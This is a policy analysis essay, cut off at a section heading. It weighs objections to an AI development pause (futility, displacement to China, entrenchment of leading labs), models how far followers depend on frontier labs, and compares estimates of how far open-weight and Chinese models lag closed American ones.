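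If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, then a drop from a 10-fold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Together they would double the cost of training and, by the same arithmetic, shorten America's lead by about four to seven months, which is much of the lead Amodei now estimates.

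A pause would delay the labs that observe it, rather than add a percentage to the cost of a training run. If Chinese labs kept their speed, a six-month pause would let them gain six months on the paused labs. Alexander's figure is therefore a good reply to Johnson, who told CNN that America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI, but it doesn't show that a pause would have little effect on the race. Alexander doesn't claim that it does, and he points out that most people who want a pause want China to pause too, including the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty.

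Alexander also compares safety rules with chip exports. The Institute for Progress estimated that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling went on as before. If America allowed sales of advanced chips to China, Alexander puts the advantage at about twofold. By the same arithmetic as before, falling from tenfold to twofold would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months. So he finds it strange that Sacks opposed safety regulation for the sake of the race while trying to loosen the controls on chips. Alexander is also unsure whether safety rules shrink the lead at all, since some make it harder for Chinese spies to steal model weights.

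Ding thinks tighter chip controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety, a drawback that Alexander leaves out. That would matter a great deal if the pause eventually had to include China.

### A freeze protects the companies in front

David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer of open models. He estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, explained that a small company normally wins customers by offering something better, and if it can't improve its product, it has to sell itself to a bigger rival or close.

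Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a privately agreed slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on similar grounds. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that the customers' paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is much easier to accept for a company acting alone than for several companies agreeing on a speed.

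Chinese commentators make the same complaint about whole countries. In *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls the slowdown an attempt to protect the commercial advantage of closed models and make it harder for China to catch up. He thinks Altman supports outside evaluators because they would let a few American companies write the rules. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't put them far enough ahead.

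Xiang is right that one aim is to hold China back, since Amodei openly supports chip controls for that purpose. But that doesn't mean the safety worry is a pretence. Everyone quoted here has something to gain, including Bellamy, who wants to compete with OpenAI for customers, and the Chinese state, which wants access to the chips.

In the July statement on open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They also warned that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas, according to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026). The statement was about limits on open models, not a pause.

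### Whether the objections fit together

A pause leads to concentration only if the followers stop as well. If they could continue while the leaders paused, the freeze would help Bellamy's institute, which would catch up in about six months at its usual speed. The objections therefore depend on whom the rule stops, and at what level.

| Who has to stop | What happens to a follower | Objections that can apply |
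|---|---|---|
| Only the leaders | It catches up and may overtake | Futility, displacement |
| Everyone, at the leaders' present level | It catches up and then stops | Futility for today's capabilities; concentration until it catches up |
| Everyone, at their own present level | It stays behind | Concentration |
| Everyone in America, nobody in China | American followers stay behind; Chinese ones catch up | All three |

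Bellamy describes a freeze in which everyone stops where they are. Amodei's proposed law exempts smaller companies, so it would probably help Bellamy's institute, and Karnofsky's compute limit would let smaller American companies catch up too. Pacing would help followers less if it slowed everyone in proportion. If all developers moved at half speed, a company that needs six months to reach today's best model would need twelve.

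Exempting smaller companies doesn't satisfy everyone. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress whose full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The first analysis he saw admitted that the bill wouldn't kill open source, but still called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz rejects this objection because no law can let anyone publish any open model regardless of the consequences and also deal with catastrophic risks. But the fear has some basis, since a small company that is exempt today has to trust that it will still be exempt when its models get better, which is when the government would have the most reason to include it.

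All three objections can apply together if American law stops every American company but no Chinese ones. American start-ups would be stuck behind OpenAI while Chinese labs overtook both. This is the worst version of a pause, and critics who list all the harms at once are usually arguing against this version, perhaps without noticing.

Critics can also raise objections that apply to different cases, as Belrose explicitly did. She thought that a worldwide pause was probably out of reach, and that if governments did manage one, the global authority needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. These objections are consistent, but supporters of a particular pause have to answer only the ones that apply to it.

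Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze in which America and China both stop training and releasing new models until they can be sure of keeping control. If both complied, displacement to China would no longer be a problem, but concentration would remain, and each country would still need a way to tell whether the other had stopped. Amodei says that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't be a military disaster. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, joint testing of new models would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He argues, though, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

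## The view that followers are slowed in part

Many people who fear that China would overtake America if American labs paused also say that Chinese labs copy American models. MTS Live's *America First*, which came out soon after Kimi K3, points out that these two claims are in tension. If Chinese labs advance mainly by following American ones, slowing the American labs might slow AI everywhere, without a treaty. The author admits that this is speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

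In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued in more detail that followers slow down when the leaders do, but by less. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps up with far less effort because there is less wind. Cyclists call this drafting. ChinaTalk prefers the word to "distillation" because training on a stronger model's outputs is only one way followers save effort. A lab that is a few months behind can also use methods that others have already tested, buy training data after the price has dropped, pick up ideas from gossip, or steal secrets.

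### Seven months behind, or thirteen

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind American labs and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP) on how big a lead America's extra computing power should give it. On this estimate, drafting cancels about half of the lead that American labs would otherwise have.

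ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and could regulate its own labs without needing an agreement with China. It considers limits on what goes into models and longer waits before release. It expects America to lose a chunk of its lead under the limits, but probably not all of it.

Other estimates are similar. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft says the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says China is keeping up but couldn't do so without American help. These estimates aren't fully independent, because 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both use a figure of roughly 16 to 1 for America's advantage in computing power. If that figure is wrong,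 both are off in the same direction.

A year earlier, Scott Alexander described a much greater dependence in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that China planned to smuggle chips and take American advances, which would keep it one to two years behind instead of four to five. Most analysts now put the gap at well under a year, so he overestimated how far behind China would be if it copied. He may also have overestimated the gap without copying.

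ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months is for a case in which Chinese labs can't draw on American models. In a pause they still could, because today's American models would stay on sale. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* directly estimates what matters for a pause, which is how long a follower would take to catch up after the leaders stopped. It puts the raw American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms.

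Hindustan Times reports another comparison, in which China is a water-skier towed by an American speedboat. The skier may go faster than the boat for a while but never overtakes it. This comparison overstates China's dependence, since a skier sinks when the boat stops. Companies with their own chips, money and researchers seem closer to a cyclist who loses the rider in front and has to push harder but keeps moving.

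### A pause in numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows what follows from partial dependence. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Measure capability in months of the leaders' progress before the pause. The best model at the start of the pause is at level 0, the frozen frontier, and a model at level 6 is as far beyond it as the leaders would have got in six months. The calculation needs four numbers:

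- *G* is the gap, in months, between the leaders and a follower when the pause begins.
- *P* is the length of the pause, which binds only the leaders.
- *H* is the month in which the follower passes the frozen frontier.
- *r* is the follower's speed after that, relative to the leaders' former speed.

Passing the frontier is harder than matching it. A follower might match it by copying and then get stuck, because it lacks the computing power to train anything better. *H* is the month in which the follower passes the frontier.

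At the end of the pause, the world frontier is behind where it would have been by

min(*P*, *H*) + max(0, *P* − *H*) × (1 − *r*) months.

Suppose the leading labs pause for 12 months, and a follower passes the frontier after seven months and then advances at half the leaders' old speed. The frontier doesn't move for the first seven months. In the remaining five, the follower makes progress that would have taken the leaders two and a half months, so the frontier loses another two and a half months. The total delay is 9.5 months.

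The table uses *G* = 7 and three kinds of follower. The independent follower copies the leaders' last models and then continues at the leaders' old speed. The waiting follower can't pass the frontier until month 13, when it has enough computing power of its own. This treats ChinaTalk's 13 months as a waiting time, which is right only if Chinese computing power keeps growing about as fast as America's did. The half-speed follower passes the frontier in month 7 and then slows down.

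| Follower | Frontier delay, 6-month pause | Frontier delay, 12-month pause | Frontier delay, 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*H* = 7, *r* = 1) | 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Waiting (*H* = 13, *r* = 1) | 6 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| Half-speed (*H* = 7, *r* = 0.5) | 6 months | 9.5 months | 15.5 months |

A six-month pause delays the frontier by six months in every case, because no follower passes it before month 7. So if all the leaders pause for only a short time, the delay is the same whether or not the followers can innovate by themselves.

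Partial slowing makes a big difference in a long pause. With an independent follower, a two-year pause delays the frontier no more than a seven-month one. With a half-speed follower, each extra month of pause still adds half a month of delay. If the pause lasts more than 19 months, the frontier is delayed more with a half-speed follower than with a waiting follower, although the half-speed follower takes the lead six months sooner.

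The figures assume that when the leaders resume, they start from the best model in the world, even if a follower built it. That is plausible if the follower publishes its weights and methods, since the former leaders can then build on them. If they had to resume from level 0 after a 24-month pause, they would need another 17 months to catch the half-speed follower, by which time the delay would have grown from 15.5 months to the full 24.

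A government that refuses to be overtaken would end the pause by month *H*. The AI Futures Project proposes this for America, which could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In that case *r* has no effect, and each month of pause delays the frontier by a month until the lead runs out. The group therefore thinks slowing down at home can gain "at most a year or so", while an agreement with China could gain years or even decades.

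Even a pause too short to eliminate the lead would shrink it. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If China caught up at a steady rate, a six-month pause would reduce a seven-month lead to one month if China needed seven months to close the gap, and to nearly four months if it needed 13. Each month of pause would therefore shorten the lead by between about half a month and a month. Sacks is right that every month counts, but a month may count for only about half as much as he implies.

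### When the followers get it

A pause can delay the frontier without delaying the followers. Without a pause, the leaders would reach level 6 in month 6, and a follower seven months behind would reach it in month 13. If the leaders pause for a year and the follower is independent, it passes the frozen frontier in month 7 and still reaches level 6 in month 13. The world's first level-6 model therefore arrives seven months later than it would have without the pause.

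For a capability *x* months beyond the frozen frontier, the follower's delay is

min(*P*, (*H* − *G*) + *x* × (1/*r* − 1)) months.

*H* − *G* is the extra time the follower needs to pass the frontier because nobody is ahead of it. The term with *x* is the time it then loses by moving more slowly than the leaders did before the pause. If the old gap returns after the pause, the delay can't exceed *P*, because the follower could go back to copying and would get everything *P* months later than it would have without the pause.

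With *x* = 6 and *P* = 12, the independent follower is not delayed, and the other two each reach level 6 six months late, in month 19. The waiting follower loses all six months before it passes the frontier, so it is six months late with everything new. The half-speed follower loses them gradually and is only two months late with a level-2 model. If the dangerous capability is just beyond today's best models, a half-speed follower is therefore much less reassuring than a waiting one.

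A training pause can slow the spread only of capabilities that nobody has built yet. On these numbers, a follower matches today's best models in about month 7 whether or not the leaders pause. A government worried about Mythos's hacking capabilities would have to repair software or restrict access to the models, because stopping the next training run wouldn't keep those capabilities from spreading.

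ChinaTalk estimates that American labs add about two months to their real lead by keeping their best models in-house for months before release. If these labs paused training but kept releasing models they had already finished, followers would have new models to learn from for the first couple of months of the pause.

A pause can leave defenders with less warning even if it delays the follower. With the waiting follower and a 12-month pause, the leaders resume in month 12 and reach level 6 in month 18, and the follower reaches it in month 19. Defenders then have one month with a closed model instead of seven. The leaders might widen their lead faster than this, because they could use the chips they bought during the pause.

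Amodei wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation as well as a slowdown, but by this arithmetic their effects on followers seem to partly overlap. Suppose a crackdown stopped all drafting on the leaders' work and the gap grew to 13 months. The follower would then reach level 6 in month 19 without a pause. A year's pause wouldn't delay it any further, because it would already be getting nothing from the leaders. The pause would still delay the world's first level-6 model by a year.

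So if the crackdown works, someone who mainly fears free copies should expect less from a pause. This doesn't apply to someone who fears that a leader will lose control of its own model. Anthropic has said that acting against both distillation and evasion of the chip controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The low end of that range is close to ChinaTalk's figure for a world without drafting.

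### What each side has to assume

The argument that a pause is futile because other developers will reach the same capabilities anyway holds only if *H* = *G* and *r* is at least 1. Those conditions describe the independent follower, whose progress the pause doesn't affect. Even under them, a 12-month pause delays the frontier by seven months.

Displacement depends on whether *P* is longer than *H*. A low *r* does little to prevent it, because the half-speed follower also takes the lead in month 7 of a year-long pause, though it doesn't get far ahead. America could therefore lose first place even if Nora Belrose's prediction is right and AI outside the pausing countries improves somewhat more slowly.

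A pause delays the frontier by its full length only if *P* is shorter than *H*. It delays the followers only if *H* is greater than *G* or *r* is less than 1. A pause could gain Amodei's extra year if China would take a year to catch up. Two extra years would be much harder to gain, since a 24-month pause delays the frontier by at most 15.5 months in the table.

ChinaTalk's position fits an *H* between 7 and 13, an *r* below 1, or both. ChinaTalk doesn't give a value for *r*, which is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate because no Chinese lab has yet had to work with nobody ahead of it.

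The trends scaling01 calculated give a rough idea of *r*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, the Chinese lab Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Moonshot was moving at about 55% of Anthropic's speed but 97% of OpenAI's, and Z.ai was faster than OpenAI. Anthropic's figure drops to 18.1 without one model, Mythos Preview. The Chinese labs made these gains while they could still benefit from following the leaders, so they would probably be slower on their own, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

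Some Chinese executives think copying makes it harder to lead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best help ByteDance keep catching up and would hardly let it surpass anyone. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality.

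These remarks suggest an *H* greater than *G* and an *r* below 1, though Zhang may have had other motives, since The Information reported that the ban was meant to avoid angering the White House. The ban also shows that a follower can change its habits. If the leaders stopped for two years, more Chinese labs would have a reason to do what Zhang did, and *r* might rise during the pause.

There is also a psychological reason to expect a low *r*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, where other labs learn from one lab's breakthrough that something is possible and then work hard to do it too. A lab at the frontier doesn't have that assurance and has to spend money on ideas that may not work, as the leaders do now.

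Chinese labs may be slowing down for reasons unrelated to a pause. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls China's deficit in computing power large and growing. In November 2026, America restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up about a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. For every further tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops, it projects an added delay of just over a month in China's frontier computing power by the end of 2028.

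Martin Lau, Tencent's president, has already told analysts that training of the company's models will slow, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If the controls hold, they make it more realistic that a follower would wait. They would also make it hard to tell how much a pause had done. If American labs paused in 2027 and Chinese progress slowed, supporters of the pause and supporters of the controls would both claim credit.

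### What the arithmetic leaves out

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen China's gap with the leaders from 3–6 months to about 9 months. How soon someone passes the frozen frontier also depends on the fastest developer outside the pause, which may well be American. If an American lab two months behind the leaders didn't have to stop and kept its pace, a 12-month pause would delay the frontier by two months. ChinaTalk's conclusion is about a slowdown of the American industry, so it doesn't support a pause by one or two companies.

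The fastest follower may also be one that doesn't publish its weights. Mint expects the new chip controls to hurt DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai most, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips and have income from other businesses. If one of those three larger companies overtook the leading American labs and kept its weights private, America could lose first place long before anyone could download a better model.

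A single *H* also hides differences between skills. On an Artificial Analysis index weighted heavily towards programming and AI agents, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, much less than on the broader Epoch index. *H* might therefore be a few months for programming and more than a year for mathematics. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have also gained most from following the leaders in programming by AI agents. If so, they would catch up soonest in that skill, and perhaps slow down most in it once they were in front.

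This matters because AI systems help with AI research mostly by programming. The arithmetic assumes that the leaders would have kept a constant speed, but if AI is speeding up research, a pause also prevents the faster progress they would have made. A follower that matches the frozen frontier gets the same research help, so it could move faster than the leaders did before the pause. With *H* = 7 and *r* = 1.5, the follower would have cut the delay from a 12-month pause to 4.5 months by the end of the pause, measured against the leaders' old speed. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that much less is known about how much this will accelerate AI.

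After the pause, the leaders may move faster than before because they will have unused chips and ideas. If they ran at one and a half times their old speed for a year, they would recover six months of the delay. AI Futures Project calls such stockpiles "dry tinder", though it worries about them more after a long international agreement than after a short American pause.

Theft could matter more than any other factor. A government that steals a model's weights doesn't need seven months to copy the model, so *G* is close to zero at the time of the theft. AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a state, and that if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it immediately afterward. If the labs slowed down and used the time to improve their security, America might have a bigger lead over China at the levels of capability where the lead matters most.

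## How long replication takes

The calculation above assumed a seven-month gap. In measurements published in 2026, the best open-weight models were about six weeks to ten months behind the best closed ones. Followers catch up faster at some skills than others, but much of the variation in these estimates comes from which tests people use and how they calculate the lag.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

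OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version by June and then decided not to publish it. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica that took about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI published its own weights in November.

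GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took much longer to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The volunteer collective EleutherAI released a 6-billion-parameter model in June 2021 and a 20-billion-parameter one in February 2022. Models as large as GPT-3 came from groups with far bigger computers. Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022, and an international collaboration released BLOOM that July, after training it on a French public supercomputer. Both were usually somewhat weaker than GPT-3.

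Academics did better with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won an international contest in November 2020. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington set out to build a similar system when DeepMind had given only an outline of its method. In June 2021, before DeepMind published its full paper and code, the laboratory posted RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

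| First system | Follower | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's replica, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI, May 2020 | OPT-175B, Meta, May 2022 | 23 |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, University of Washington, June 2021 | under 7 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta, July 2024 | 16 |
| o1-preview, OpenAI, September 2024 | R1, DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4.3 |
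| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, Moonshot, April 2026 | 4.8 |

The two long intervals are the ones in which the follower first needed an enormous training run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4, even though Meta was following OpenAI. For R1, DeepSeek could instead start with a model it had already built and apply its own version of the training method introduced with OpenAI's o1-preview, which teaches models to reason at length before answering.

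The 4.3-month figure for R1 is also the shortest estimate available. R1 beat several of o1-preview's scores, but on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, no open model had caught up with the first reasoning models after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025).

Chinese labs released new models every few weeks in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro all appeared in late April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, American officials and executives had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 entered the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in third place worldwide. By mid-September it had fallen to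 ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### The gap reopens with each new method

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. Labs first made models bigger, then taught them to reason, and then trained them as agents that carry out long tasks with tools. At the start of each era, one lab gets ahead with a new method. The others work out what it did, and the gap closes until somebody finds the next method.

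Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis chose benchmarks typical of each era, scaled the scores so that the best result on each benchmark was 100, and averaged them. In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale. In the second, R1 started only 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated R1 closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

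Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the third depends on which model the delay is measured from. Open models took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. A follower that catches up with the first model of an era is also still some way behind the frontier. The two leading American companies released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era, so they would typically have released two or three more by the time Kimi K2.6 passed the first.

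If the cycle is real, the timing of a pause matters a good deal, because followers would be far behind the leaders just after a new method appears but close behind them late in an era.

### One gap, worked by hand

Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it only 71 days behind the closed frontier. Both figures are right, because the second is measured from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier and which was about level with Meta's model. Meta's model was well above GPT-4, so people who wanted a free equivalent of GPT-4 had to wait more than a year but got a better model.

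A common way to measure such waits is to pick a score and start a clock when the first closed model reaches it. The clock stops when the first open-weight model gets there. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 are enough to try this on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Weights | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
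| Kimi K2.6 | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

The measured gap depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 150, GPT-5 reaches it on 7 August and Kimi K2.6 passes it on 20 April, 256 days (8.4 months) later. At 151, GPT-5 falls short and Gemini 3 Pro is the first to reach the threshold, so the gap shrinks to 153 days (5.0 months). At 152, Kimi K2.6 falls short, so the gap is still open.

Small errors in a score also produce large errors in the estimated gap. If the frontier gains *a* points a year, an error of *e* points shifts the gap by 12*e*/*a* months. At OpenAI's rate of 14.3 points a year, one point corresponds to about 25 days. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which spans nine months at that rate. The uncertainty about the gap is smaller, since some of the error affects all the models on the index together, but it is still too large to justify quoting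 the gap to the nearest week.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured, and it is shortest on the day a model is released. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. If no other open model had improved on it, the lag would have grown to 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro came out.

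### What the averages say

The Epoch index borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. As scaling01 explains, it gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. In its usual form, the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A steeper slope means the benchmark separates models near that level more sharply. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

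In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models were on average 3 months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the comparison in May for the period since January, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and found a lag of 4 months, or 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by roughly 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the 4-month figure may understate the gap in capability.

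Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 14. The estimate includes closed Chinese models too, which should make the gap smaller. But it also includes years when Chinese labs were much further behind and Meta was releasing some of the best open models.

Another estimate uses METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task takes humans when a model can complete it 50% of the time. In September 2026, Firefox maker Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted trends to these horizons and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models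 would take the lead in about 11 months. scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index also cross, in late 2027, but trend lines fitted the same way to Epoch's index never cross.

### Public tests and private ones

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks applied the threshold method on a much larger scale. For most benchmarks it set a threshold every five percentage points and dated each gap to the day the open model closed it. This produced about 110 usable gaps. The analysts excluded a crossing if an untested model had probably crossed the threshold earlier. They had an AI model make most of these judgments and overruled some of them, always to restore a gap it had excluded.

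Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks whose questions are public, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private. The obvious explanation is that developers train, deliberately or not, on the public questions or very similar tasks. A lab that wants attention for a new release also has an incentive to practise for the tests that journalists quote.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It judged the model to be about 8 months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't have picked those DeepSeek did badly on.

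V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On public problems from a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro also scored lower on a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%.

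CAISI also uses item response theory, but it models individual tasks and doesn't fit a separate slope for each one. It put V4 Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index and for the first time gave 60% of the weight to private questions or hidden answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open one went from 3 points to 12, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The 12-point figure understated the gap because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, though its weights weren't out yet. Among models that people could download, the best scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

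One of the models that scored 32 was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That same month, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an analysis in which V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on another benchmark, LiveBench, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Both results are real, so a politician could quote either comparison.

| Open model | Who measured | On what | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, as cited by CAISI | DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 months |
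| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | CAISI's own suite | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months |

Training for the benchmarks probably explains only part of the gap. The new Artificial Analysis index also gives more weight to long tasks for agents, and PortBench is a long task as well as a secret one, so open models might just be worse at long tasks. The private benchmarks also leak. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, for instance, which may have helped its models reach thresholds early and made the gap look wider than it is.

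Still, most people who run these tests suspect that the gap in real work is at least as big as the gap on private benchmarks. Leading labs have more paying customers to learn from and less need to care about scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they kept using Fable for their daily work. The gap in cybersecurity falls in between, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

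The estimated effect of a pause depends on which test is used. If followers were fully independent, a year-long pause would delay the world frontier by four months on Epoch's average and by about nine on the private benchmarks. The private figure is probably the better guide for new and dangerous skills, because developers can't prepare for a test that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether the gap is growing

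The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since then on both public and private tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb, found nearly the reverse using the Artificial Analysis index. On that index, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

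The widest gap in one series and the narrowest in the other occurred about a month apart. DeepSeek released V3 at the end of December and R1, the first open model to use the new reasoning method well, on 20 January. A trend that starts just before R1 is likely to show the gap shrinking, while one that starts with R1 is likely to show it growing. Epoch's change from 3 months to 4 is too small to settle which way the gap is moving.

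The scores from the end of 2026 don't settle it either. In late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. That 18-point gap is far wider than the three points of the summer, but Artificial Analysis had changed the test in between. Raschka avoids this problem by using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models from different years. On that scale R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. So the gap between American and Chinese developers can shrink while American users who won't use Chinese models see no improvement.

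### Release dates and faulty hosting

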